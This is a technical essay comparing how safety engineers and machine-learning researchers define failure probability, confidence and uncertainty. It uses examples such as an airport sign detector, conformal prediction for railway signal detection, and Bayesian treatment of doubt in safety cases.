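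Pai states the theorem for models that choose between two answers, but the same steps work for any number of answers. What they do require is that each input has only one correct answer. Images in which dense fog hides the sign do not meet this condition. Suppose that 70% of the times a certain grey image appears, there is a sign in front of the aircraft. A network that answers "sign" will be wrong 30% of the time on that image, so e(x) cannot be just 0 or 1. The remedy is to replace e(x) with q(x), the probability that the network's answer to x is wrong:

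P(failure) = Σₓ q(x) × Pr(x)

With this change the probability of failure equals the statistical risk again. For the grey image, q(x) is 0.3.

### What software reliability engineers require

Pai's definition resembles an older idea from software reliability engineering. John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, promoted the operational profile as a basis for testing, so that testers would use each function of a program in proportion to how often people use it. Bev Littlewood, a British statistician, had been publishing on the probability of software failure since the early 1970s. Daniels and Tudor recount that in 2016 Littlewood and the safety consultant Peter Ladkin accepted that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever they recur. For Littlewood and Ladkin, the uncertainty was about when those circumstances would arise.

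Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied to Daniels and Tudor by setting out when this reasoning applies. The assessor must first define a trial, with a known starting state, a triggering input, and an outcome that counts as success or failure. The probability of success must be the same in every trial and must not depend on earlier ones. Ladkin's example is a simplified device that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If an input line stays high for a set time, the device must send a shutdown command. It then clears all its memory, so each demand starts from the same state. Operators also have decades of experience of the conditions in which demands occur.

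The program with the counter does not meet these conditions, because it stores a count of its runs. In the leap-year example the date is an input, and a test that ended on 28 February 2020 contained no later dates, so it provided little basis for confidence about the next day. Ladkin therefore regards both as examples of bad modelling. Ladkin also points out a drawback of refusing to use statistics. One company's industrial sensors had gone decades without a failure caused by software, but they were older than the current version of IEC 61508. To use them in a new application, the company would nominally have to rewrite the software, replacing a program that had a long record with one that had hardly any.

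Daniels and Tudor concede that a constant probability of failure might be justified for a simple interlock that keeps no memory between runs. A neural network like the one in the sign detector comes closer to this condition than most ordinary software because, as Pai notes, its answer depends only on the current image. But the network receives images in sequence, and one foggy image usually follows another, so its errors can be far from independent even when its long-run error rate is well defined. An assessor may therefore use that rate, but may not multiply it by itself to calculate the probability of consecutive errors.

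### How practitioners disagreed

The question came up when aviation committees began drafting a standard for machine learning. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) wrote to the System Safety mailing list that the committees were divided over whether trained models have failure rates, with "the same dichotomy" of opinions as for conventional software. Pai also thought the European regulator was contradicting itself by accepting failure rates for models but not for software, and asked for arguments. The list's *August 2023 Archives by date* (SystemSafety mailing list, 2023) shows no replies under that subject line.

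A year later the members did argue about conventional software. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, Ladkin (2024) described an experienced Australian assessor's objection to a proposed revision of IEC 61508. The assessor doubted that a program has an average probability of failure, because software execution is deterministic and therefore not random. Derek Jones, who writes about evidence-based software engineering, agreed with the assessor about software. Ladkin called the assessor "demonstrably wrong" about functions that run on demand, because their failure probability follows from the operational profile. Jones replied that list members had already debunked Ladkin's model in 2017.

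Ladkin was less sure about software that runs continuously. He had tried treating a control system as a routine that samples its sensors hundreds of times a second and calls an on-demand function each time. He rejected this because a controller that calculates rates of change has to remember recent values, which makes its trials depend on one another. Ladkin wrote that an assessor is "largely out of luck" with on-demand functions that have such a memory. In the alerting system, the network has no memory but the software that counts detections over several images does, so a probability of failure per image is easier to defend than a failure rate per hour.

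Other members questioned whether real programs are deterministic. Jones (2024) called them deterministic only in an ideal sense, since background radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory every day or two, but considered them deterministic enough for many tasks. Peter Bishop, of the British safety consultancy Adelard, had checked the code of a real-time industrial product. Bishop (2024) reported that most of the faults that mattered came from processes interfering with one another, and that repeating a test did not always reproduce the failure.

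None of these messages was about neural networks, so they are only indirect evidence of what the members would have told Pai. Jones, at least, would probably not have made an exception for neural networks, having described learned models as "essentially programs" in *Failure Modes in ML* (2019). Ladkin defends failure probabilities for conventional software, but in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) calls it an open question how anyone can verify machine-learning components for safety-critical use.

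### Errors that repeat and cluster

A technician replaces a worn-out valve after it fails, but a network that misreads an image will misread it again, in every aircraft that carries the same software. Suppose that the aircraft in a fleet approach 1,000 different No Entry signs equally often, and that the network always misses one of them because a lamp post partly hides it. The probability of a miss, averaged over the fleet, is one in 1,000 per approach, but for crews who taxi past that sign every morning it is 100% each time.

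The average still correctly predicts the number of missed signs across the fleet, and quantitative safety objectives in aviation already use averages of this sort. But it is a poor guide to the risk for any particular crew, and it is hard to measure. Suppose a tester collects 10,000 images by photographing 100 of the 1,000 signs 100 times each. There is a 90% chance that the half-hidden sign is not among those 100, in which case the measured error rate is zero. If it is among them, the network misses it in all 100 images and the measured rate is 1%. The true rate is 0.1%, so the test gives either zero or ten times the true rate.

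Braband and Schäbe similarly warn that errors can cluster. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and if the boundary between two regions is slightly misplaced, it misclassifies a neighbourhood of similar inputs. One error in the training data can therefore indicate many errors in use, or it can be a harmless outlier. Braband and Schäbe conclude that developers must weight errors by importance rather than simply count them, which they admit may be difficult when inputs have many dimensions. Pai's formula includes one such weight, the probability of each input, but using it requires knowing how often the aircraft will encounter inputs from that neighbourhood.

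### What counts as a correct answer

All these definitions of failure require a correct answer to compare with the model's. The shutdown valve's specification requires it to close when the pressure exceeds a limit, but nobody can write such a rule for images. Pai's definitions refer to a true function that gives the correct answer for every input, which Pai notes is usually unknown. Tests use labels instead, usually made by people.

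Labelling mistakes limit how small a failure probability a test can measure. Suppose a detector is wrong on 0.5% of images, and the labels are wrong on 1% of images, independently of the detector. The test will show disagreement on about 1.5% of images, three times the true error rate. If the detector has learned the labellers' mistakes, the test will instead understate its error rate. A detector that misses exactly the signs the labellers missed will have a measured error rate of zero.

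A developer can avoid this problem for No Entry signs, because a sign is either there or not, whatever the image looks like. The developer can take the correct answer from a survey of the airport and define failure as an approach to a surveyed sign without an alert. The specification then concerns an event on the taxiway rather than an image. A missed alert counts as a failure even when fog hides the sign, as it should if the crew is relying on the alert.

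Other perception tasks have no equivalent of the survey. A pedestrian detector may meet a person on an advertising poster, a reflection in a shop window, or someone half inside a parked car. Engineers can write a rule for each of these, but they will not anticipate every case, and reasonable labellers may disagree about cases the rules don't cover. For such inputs, the failure probability depends partly on whose judgement the developer adopts.

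Even a complete specification would not be enough, because it might be unsafe. Daniels and Tudor describe the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents as cases where the flight-control software met its requirements, which made it push the nose down after a sensor had failed. By its specification, the software did not fail on either flight. Khlaaf makes the same point about AI developers who equate safety with a system doing what they intended.

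### A number for one environment

The formula includes Pr(x), so the result applies to a network in a particular environment. Daniels and Tudor see this dependence as a weakness of all software reliability figures. They cite the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose software had worked on Ariane 4 but failed under the different flight conditions of Ariane 5.

Hardware failure rates also depend on the environment. A computer fails more often in a hot, vibrating equipment bay than in an office. But engineers usually know which conditions affect a piece of hardware and roughly how much. With software, they may not even know what the inputs are. Ladkin retells an incident in which experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals around a ship and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer told them that the radar did not use satellite navigation, but one small component inside it relied on the satellite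 timing signal.

Ladkin concludes that developers of critical systems must know exactly what their programs take as input. Developers who use a camera and a neural network know that the input is the image, but not which features of the image determine the answer. New paint on the signs or a different camera lens might make no difference, or it might cause the network to give wrong answers for thousands of images it would otherwise have got right.

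### Models that choose their answers at random

Unlike the network discussed so far, many models that generate text can give different answers to the same input. At each step they calculate a probability for every possible next word and pick one at random, weighted by those probabilities, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

Engineers sometimes treat all machine learning as random in this way. *Safety of software intensive systems from first principles*, a white paper from the software company Codethink, lists functions that rely on AI models alongside functions that rely on randomisation as things that cannot be considered deterministic by definition. That is too broad, because a frozen image classifier normally makes no random choices, and developers can usually turn off the random choices in a text model too.

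If they leave it on, the formula with q(x) still works, but q(x) now includes the chance that the lottery picks a wrong answer. Two models with the same overall probability of failure can then behave differently. Suppose one model always gets the same one question in 1,000 wrong, while another gets every question wrong one time in 1,000. If users ask each question twice, the first model gets one question in 1,000 wrong both times, while the second does so for only one in a million, provided the two draws are independent. To find out which kind of model they have, testers need to ask many different questions and repeat individual questions many times.

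## What does "confidence" mean in each field?

An engineer could attach the words "99% confidence" to the sign detector in at least four ways.

| Use of the word | What the 99% describes |
|---|---|
| Confidence level of a bound | In at least 99% of repeated tests, the calculated limit on the failure probability would be correct |
| 1 − δ in learning theory | For at least 99% of the datasets a developer could have drawn, the measured error rate is within a stated distance of the true one |
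| Confidence score | The network's output for one image is 0.99 |
| Degree of belief | An assessor considers a safety claim 99% likely to be true |

A decision to approve an aircraft depends on a degree of belief. The other figures can be evidence for that belief, but they cannot replace it.

### Bounds that hold in most repetitions

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 test demands without failing. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand would pass them all with probability 0.999⁴⁶⁰², or about 1%. The tester can therefore claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻³.

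Strictly, the 99% describes the tester's procedure. The system's failure probability is a fixed number, either above the limit or below it. To say that this particular system has a 99% chance of being below the limit, the tester needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values before the test. If the prior treats all values as equally likely, this claim about the system requires 4,602 successful demands, while the claim about the procedure requires 4,603. Under a different prior, the two numbers can be far apart.

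Learning theorists make a similar statement about error rates. For a fixed model and n independent test examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability δ that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε:

δ ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

So 1 − δ is a confidence level, but the terms are easy to misread. Some authors call ε the "accuracy" and δ the "confidence", so a "confidence" of 0.001 is excellent. Pai renames them "tolerance" and "probabilistic upper bound" because people who certify aircraft would misread the usual terms. Delseny and colleagues even swap the symbols, using δ for the probability and ε for the gap in one passage, then the reverse a few pages later, where they call ε the confidence level.

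For the sign detector, Pai chooses a tolerance of 0.012 and sets δ to 10⁻³ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. This match is only a convention, because the safety objective limits how often the alert fails, whereas δ is the chance that an unlucky set of images misleads the tester.

Hoeffding's inequality in this form does not apply to the training data, because training selects the model that does well on those examples. A bound based on training data has to hold for every model that training could have produced, which makes it much looser. Delseny and colleagues note that most such bounds are too loose to explain why deep networks work.

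### The score a network attaches to its answer

A classifier first calculates a raw number for each possible answer, say 4 for "sign" and 0 for "no sign". The softmax function then turns the raw numbers z into positive scores that add up to 1:

score of answer k = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₘ))

"Sign" gets e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁰), or 98.2%. Doubling both raw numbers would raise this to 99.97% without changing any of the network's answers. Delseny and colleagues note that such scores satisfy the axioms of probability, but warn that it is usually wrong to read them as the chance of being right unless the developer has taken particular care.

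A machine-learning model is calibrated if its confidence scores match its success rates, so that 90% of the predictions with a score of 0.9 are right. Developers can check this on labelled examples and rescale the scores if they don't match.

Calibration does not make a model reliable. A model that assigns 99% confidence to each of 10,000 predictions and gets 9,900 right is perfectly calibrated, but it still fails once in a hundred predictions. Even a useless model can be calibrated. If 2,000 of 10,000 test images contain a sign, a model that predicts "no sign" with 80% confidence for every image is calibrated but misses every sign.

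Calibration also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose that 5% of the predictions with a score of 99% are for foggy images and are right 89.5% of the time, while the rest are right 99.5% of the time. Overall, these predictions are right 99% of the time, which matches the score. At an airport where fog accounts for 40% of such predictions, they are right only 95.5% of the time, but the displayed score is still 99%.

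The score can be meaningless on unfamiliar inputs. Braband and Schäbe describe a system that sorts objects into left and right. With assumed averages again of 0 for left and 4 for right, a standard deviation of 1, and both kinds of object equally common, the probability of "right" at a measurement of x is 1/(1 + e^(8 − 4x)). This gives 98% at x = 3, which is correct. At x = 40 it gives practically 100%, because the formula only compares "left" with "right". But no ordinary right object would measure 40, and a broken sensor is a far more likely explanation. Neural networks have the same weakness. Delseny and colleagues point out that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, can get high softmax scores.

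Later papers also describe raw scores as untrustworthy. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) states that object detectors' scores often overstate or understate the true uncertainty. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) gives a general reason: learning theory assumes that examples are independent and come from the same distribution as in use, which often isn't true in practice. Neither paper measures how far the scores are off, so an assessor would have to test each detector's calibration under the conditions in which it is used.

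### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about a set of answers instead of a score for one answer. It works with any trained model and requires no retraining. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied it to cameras that look for signals along French railway lines. The detector draws a box around each signal, and the aim is to widen the boxes until they contain the whole signal at least 90% of the time. The permitted error level α is therefore 0.1. The method has four steps:

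1. The developer sets aside n labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
2. For each example, the developer calculates a nonconformity score, which is larger the further the model's answer is from the correct one. For a box, this can be the number of pixels by which the signal sticks out on the worst side.
3. The developer sorts the scores and picks the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples, this is the 90th smallest.
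4. For a new image, the set includes every answer whose score would be no higher than that. If the 90th smallest score was 12 pixels, the developer widens each box by 12 pixels on every side.

The proof relies on symmetry. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the n calibration examples, and their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks. With 99 calibration examples, the chance that its score is among the lowest 90 out of 100 is 90%.

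The method also needs a minimum number of examples. The rank in step 3 cannot be higher than n, so (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to n ≥ 1/α − 1. Nine examples are enough for α = 0.1, but α = 10⁻⁴ requires 9,999 and α = 10⁻⁹ requires 999,999,999. With fewer, the set must contain every possible answer to meet the guarantee.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, each with a new calibration set and a new test image. A railway, however, would calibrate one detector and install it in all its trains. A single detector's coverage, the share of cases in which its prediction set contains the right answer, can fall well below the average when the calibration set is small, as Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*.

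For α = 10⁻⁴, the developer needs at least 9,999 calibration examples. With exactly that many, the margin equals the largest error in the calibration set. There is a 37% chance (0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹) that none of the examples falls in the worst 0.01% of cases, and the detector's own error rate is then above 10⁻⁴. To be 99% confident that this detector's error rate stays below 10⁻⁴, the developer would need about 46,000 examples if the margin is again the largest error. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a guarantee of this kind for a single calibrated model, which approaches the usual guarantee as the calibration set grows.

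The guarantee also holds only on average across conditions. A detector could cover 92% of signals in clear weather and 54% in fog and still reach 90% overall if one image in twenty is foggy. The developer can calibrate separately for fog, but then needs enough foggy examples. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues describe the same problem in aircraft design, where engineers want a separate error estimate for each part of the airframe and have little data for some parts.

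### Missed railway signals

Andéol and colleagues took 3,414 images from videos of 41 railway lines, leaving at least five seconds between frames to avoid using many pictures of the same signal. In the experiments with ready-made detectors, they used 1,914 images for calibration and 1,500 for testing. With their preferred scores, the widened boxes contained between 92% and 99% of the detected signals, above the target of 90%.

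This guarantee covers only detected signals, meaning those for which the detector has already drawn a roughly correct box. Of the three detectors, YOLOv5m needed the least widening, although it had the lowest average precision, a standard measure that combines precision and recall. It proposed few boxes, but those were accurate. For a fault tree, the signals it missed would matter most.

The researchers then used conformal risk control, which extends the method from right-or-wrong errors to other losses. The developer chooses the smallest margin λ for which

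n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set and B is the largest possible loss. The second term allows for the possibility that the new example incurs the largest loss. The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. One loss they used was the share of signals in an image that the boxes do not fully cover, so a signal without a box now counts.

With this loss, two of the three ready-made detectors, including YOLOv5m, could not reach α = 0.1 with any margin. A margin only widens existing boxes, so it cannot help when a detector draws none on an image with a signal. The third detector, DiffusionDet, reached the target. Another detector, DETR, was trained further on railway images. Its margin satisfied the formula, but its loss on the test images was 0.12, above the target. The guarantee allows this because it only limits the average loss over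 many repetitions.

Conformal risk control only partly provides the harm-weighted loss that safety engineers want. It accepts losses of different sizes, but the loss must never increase when the prediction set gets larger. This rules out counting false alarms, which Andéol and colleagues leave out. Severe losses also require more data. If the worst loss is 1,000 instead of 1, even α = 0.1 requires at least 9,999 examples.

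Aviation researchers are trying the same methods. Zouzou and colleagues widen the box around a runway so that it includes every corner, because later software uses the corners to work out the aircraft's position. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) presents a proof of concept for a monitor that warns test pilots before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe. In both cases the guarantee covers one step in a longer chain, and a calculation for the whole system would still have to include that step's error level.

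### How doubt changes a failure probability

An assessor combines test results, design reviews and knowledge of how the developer worked, and becomes convinced to some degree. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, treat this degree of conviction as a probability and calculate how it affects the expected failure probability.

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The claimed limit y is 0.001 and the doubt x is 0.01. The assessor has not said how bad the system might be if the claim is false. In the worst case, it fails with probability y if the claim is true and on every demand if the claim is false:

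expected failure probability ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

This comes to 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 0.011. The claim would put the system at SIL 3, while the expected value is in the range for SIL 1. Nearly all of the expected value comes from the doubt, so a stricter claim at the same confidence would barely reduce it. An assessor who wants an expected value of 10⁻³ and can claim a limit of 10⁻⁴ needs 99.91% confidence in that claim.

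The figure of 0.011 is a pessimistic upper bound. If the assessor could show that the failure probability is at most 0.1 even when the claim is false, the bound would drop to 0.002. Bloomfield and colleagues consider limits such as 0.1 harder to defend, because the assessor would need to know how bad an unknown problem could be.

Less extreme assumptions also have a noticeable effect. In one model, the most likely failure probability is 0.003, within SIL 2, but the average moves into the SIL 1 range once confidence in SIL 2 falls below about 67%. IEC 61508 requires only 70% confidence in data on hardware failures. Twelve experts were also asked to judge a real safety function. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident in SIL 2 or better, yet their answers implied an average of 0.01, which is on the boundary with SIL 1.

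Operation without failure quickly lowers the worst-case estimate, because a system that fails on every demand would fail on the first one. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is no more than 0.0005. Before any operation, the expected failure probability could be as high as 0.0105. This upper limit falls to 0.00085 after ten demands without failure and to 0.00057 after 50. It never goes below 0.0005, because the assessor has stated no belief about smaller values. The calculation assumes that the demands represent real use and that someone would notice every failure. For the alerting system, a demand would have to be a whole approach to a sign rather than a single image, since a network that misses 3% of images would probably fail within the first few dozen.

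British regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s with the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software had to have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, and the regulators accepted the new figure. Later tests supported it at a high confidence level. Bishop and colleagues note that nobody had stated how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be.

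### Adding doubt to an error rate

Braband and Schäbe propose a budget for a trained model that includes doubt of this kind. A SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten. They give half of this allowance to the hardware and half to the model:

0.05 = α + 2γ

Here α is the probability that the model misclassifies an object in the dangerous direction, and they set it at 0.025. They calculate it from unfavourable estimates of the measurement's average and spread. Each estimate has a probability γ, which they set at 0.0125, of being more favourable than the true value.

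The sum has almost the same form as Bloomfield and colleagues' ceiling, with α as the claim and 2γ as the doubt, though the exact ceiling would be 0.0494, slightly below 0.05. But γ comes from a confidence interval, so it describes how often the procedure goes wrong over many training samples, while α describes how often one model goes wrong over many objects. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that γ can be treated as the probability that the true value lies outside this particular interval only under a Bayesian interpretation with an appropriate prior.

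The prior can change the answer completely. Suppose 1,000 developers submit models that all have error rates above the limit, and the procedure wrongly passes 2.5% of such models. It approves 25 models, all of them too error-prone. If nearly all the submitted models had been good, nearly all the approved ones would be good too, even though the procedure would still pass 2.5% of the bad ones.

Even with a suitable prior, the total of 0.05 is valid only for a single demand. In the worst case, the model's error probability is either 0.025 or 1, and it stays the same on every demand. The chance that the model fails on two demands in a row is then 0.975 × 0.025² + 0.025, or about 2.6%. This is about ten times the 0.25% an assessor would get by squaring 0.05. Bishop and colleagues also warn about using their own ceiling for repeated demands.

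The formulas in the worked example also contradict its text. The text correctly gives the unfavourable case as a higher average for left objects and a lower one for right objects, which brings the groups closer together. The formulas move the groups apart, which would make errors look rarer. The approach also gets much harder at higher levels. At SIL 4, where the limit is 10⁻⁴, the same split requires 99.99875% confidence in each estimate. A small doubt about whether the measurements follow a normal distribution would then outweigh everything in the budget.

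### Confidence in a whole argument

A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, usually depends on many claims. Bloomfield and Rushby's (2024) approach to building safety cases, Assurance 2.0, includes ways to combine the confidence in each claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tries out two of them: multiplying the confidences together and adding up the doubts. If a case needs ten independent claims and the assessor is 99% confident in each, both methods give about 90% confidence in the whole case.

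When confidence in a safety argument is 90%, doubt about the argument can easily outweigh the calculated risk. Strigini (2023) considers a system whose safety case supports a risk of at most 10⁻⁶ per mission. With 90% confidence in the argument, the actual risk on the first mission could be as high as about 0.1, and it falls only as missions without accidents accumulate.

Combining confidences like this penalises thoroughness, because every additional uncertain claim lowers the total. An assessor who leaves an assumption unstated gets a higher total than one who states it. The individual confidences are also matters of judgement, an objection Burton and Herd make to numerical scoring in general. They instead examine where the doubt in an argument comes from.

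They build on earlier work that distinguishes between doubt about a claim's context, doubt about the evidence for it, and doubt about the inference from the evidence to the claim. A confidence interval addresses only part of the doubt about the evidence. It accounts for the limited number of test images, but not for whether the images are relevant to the claim or whether the developers understand which features of the environment matter.

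Burton and Herd give the example of a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, so nobody can show that the test images cover every kind. More images of the same kinds would narrow the interval without reducing this doubt. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs is similarly hard to test, because the test requires a definition of "unfamiliar" and examples of rare events. They suggest restricting where the system operates and continuing to collect evidence after it enters service. They also suggest changing the requirement so that the car must detect every obstacle, which removes the need to define a pedestrian.

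## What does "uncertainty" mean in each field?

Both fields use "aleatoric" for uncertainty that comes from chance (safety engineers often write "aleatory") and "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from not knowing enough. For example, nobody can predict when a particular camera will fail, even with a perfect record of how often such cameras fail, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. An assessor without that record is also uncertain about the failure rate, and that uncertainty is epistemic. In PSA, epistemic uncertainty is usually about how often something fails, while in machine learning it is usually about the right answer for one particular input.

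### A distribution over a failure rate

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out how the NRC wants reactor operators to handle both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Fault trees and event trees describe aleatoric uncertainty, since every basic event in them happens by chance. Epistemic uncertainty is about whether the trees and the numbers in them are right. The assessor expresses uncertainty about each failure rate as a second probability distribution, over the rate's possible values.

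A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed. Assessors describe it by its median and its error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. Suppose the camera's failure rate has a median of 10⁻⁵ per hour and an error factor of 10. The assessor then thinks the true rate is as likely to be above 10⁻⁵ as below it, and sees a 5% chance that it exceeds 10⁻⁴. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so the standard deviation σ of the logarithm is ln 10 / 1.645, or 1.40. The mean rate is

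median × e^(σ²/2) = 10⁻⁵ × e^0.98 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

The mean is so far above the median because a few very high values pull it up. The NRC generally compares means with its limits, so greater uncertainty makes it harder for a design to meet them. For example, with the same median and an error factor of 30, the mean would be 8.5 × 10⁻⁵.

### Carrying the uncertainty through a fault tree

An assessor usually finds the uncertainty of the top event by simulation:

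1. Draw a value for each uncertain failure rate from its distribution.
2. Calculate the probability of the top event from those values, as in an ordinary fault tree.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and collect the results.

The results form a distribution for the top event, and their average estimates the distribution's mean. The random error in that average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

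In the first step, the simulation must draw one failure rate per run and use it for both of the alerting system's computers. The computers are the same model, and the assessor estimated both rates from the same data, so if the true rate is higher than the assessor thinks, it is higher for both. Suppose each computer's failure probability has a mean of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight and an error factor of 10. Separate draws give a mean probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ that both fail. A shared draw multiplies this by e^(σ²), or 7.1, to give 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Drouin and colleagues work through a similar case with two valves, where separate draws make the mean 2.7 times too low.

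This effect differs from a common-cause failure, such as the loss of a shared power supply. Here the computers may fail independently and have only the assessor's ignorance about them in common. An assessment has to include both effects.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation covers only uncertainty about the values of numbers, which Drouin and colleagues call parameter uncertainty. They list two other kinds of epistemic uncertainty. The examples below apply their scheme to the alerting system.

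| Kind | What the assessor does not know | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The value of a number in the model | A computer's failure rate | A distribution, carried through by simulation |
| Model | Which of several plausible models is right | How strongly misses in successive images depend on one another | Recalculation with other models |
| Completeness | What the model leaves out | A type of sign that nobody considered | Pessimistic estimates for known omissions, safety margins for unknown ones |

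A standard example of model uncertainty in nuclear assessments is how a coolant pump's seals behave once their cooling stops. Experts don't agree on a model for this, so the assessor picks one and checks how much the result changes with another.

### Uncertainty about a single answer

Machine-learning researchers want to know how far to trust a network's answer for a given image. One method is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task from different random starting values. Another is to use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single fixed value for each. Drawing several sets of parameters from that distribution gives several answers per image, as an ensemble does.

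*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the avionics company Daedalean, compares a neural network to a sensor. Engineers can estimate a sensor's uncertainty by repeating a measurement, but a deterministic network gives the same answer to the same image every time. They can instead use an ensemble, which measures each image with several networks.

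Researchers usually split the resulting uncertainty with a formula based on entropy. For a network that gives "sign" the probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the network is certain and 1 when it gives both answers 50%. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is whatever remains:

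epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The remainder, known as mutual information, measures how much the members disagree.

| Two members' probabilities for "sign" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first row, both members are nearly sure but contradict each other, so at least one has learned something wrong. In the second, they agree that the image could be either, perhaps because fog hides the sign. The third row shows hardly any uncertainty of either kind, yet both members may be wrong, for instance because they learned from the same unrepresentative images.

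### Does the split work?

Researchers usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the formula. The proof uses coin flips, but the idea also works with signs. Suppose some airports, none of them in the training data, use an unfamiliar board that a developer considers as likely to mean No Entry as not. The developer's uncertainty about the board is one bit, and under the formula all of it is epistemic, because someone who knew the local rule would have none. Yet a million more images from the airports already in the training data would not reduce it, while one labelled image of the board would remove it.

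The definition can be defended by counting data from elsewhere as "more data". Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but points out that developers act on the narrower meaning when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. Adding a little data from elsewhere may not be enough. If a fraction η of the training images show the new board, the developer needs on the order of 1/η images before the uncertainty falls noticeably.

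Young also shows that an ensemble's disagreement can come from how the networks were trained rather than from true uncertainty. When networks fit one training set exactly, which is close to how developers build ordinary ensembles, their disagreement depends on the size of the random starting values. Ensemble members trained across many datasets can converge on the same answer while the true uncertainty remains. In one experiment, their disagreement shrank about a thousandfold although the true uncertainty had not changed.

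The two parts are also hard to tell apart in practice. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) finds that they are strongly correlated and that the epistemic part shrinks as models get larger. Part of the cause is that the members of a small ensemble can't disagree much when their average probability is close to 0 or 1. If two members assign "sign" an average probability of 0.95, the furthest apart they can be is 1.0 and 0.9, which makes the epistemic part 0.05 bits and the aleatoric part 0.23. With twenty members, one could assign 0 and the rest 1.0, and all 0.29 bits would be epistemic. Consistent with this, Christensen and colleagues find that larger ensembles reduce the problem.

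Some designs, however, can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) presents a type of model that estimates the two separately. The model's epistemic score tracked its errors, and its aleatoric score tracked disagreement between human labellers. An assessor should still want to see this separation demonstrated for the network in question.

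### A distribution over the wrong thing

The fault tree needs the probability that the network misses a sign and a distribution showing how well the assessor knows that probability. Even a perfect split would not provide these. The sign detector missed 60 of 2,000 signs in testing. If the assessor initially considers all miss probabilities equally likely, the resulting distribution has a mean of 3.05%, with a 90% chance that the true value is between 2.4% and 3.7%. This distribution is over the frequency of misses, whereas an ensemble gives a distribution over the labels "sign" and "no sign" for one image.

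The assessor's uncertainty about the miss probability can be small when the ensemble's uncertainty about individual images is large, or the reverse. After ten million test images, the assessor would know the miss probability almost exactly, even if the ensemble's members disagreed about thousands of the images. If the members agreed on every image in a test of only ten signs and missed none, the assessor could claim with 95% confidence only that the miss probability is below 26%.

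The two fields can put the same uncertainty in different categories. If the ensemble's members disagree about an image, a machine-learning researcher calls that uncertainty epistemic. The assessor treats the arrival of such an image as a matter of chance, which the failure probability already includes. It would be a mistake for the assessor to also count the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty about that probability.

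### From single answers to a frequency

Pai's formula for the probability of failure can connect the two kinds of uncertainty if the assessor has an operational profile and calibrated error probabilities for single inputs. The assessor then has to propagate the uncertainty in both to the result.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into small cells. They estimate each cell's error rate and its share of real use, with a variance for each estimate. Multiplying the two estimates for each cell and adding up the products gives a mean and a variance for the overall failure probability.

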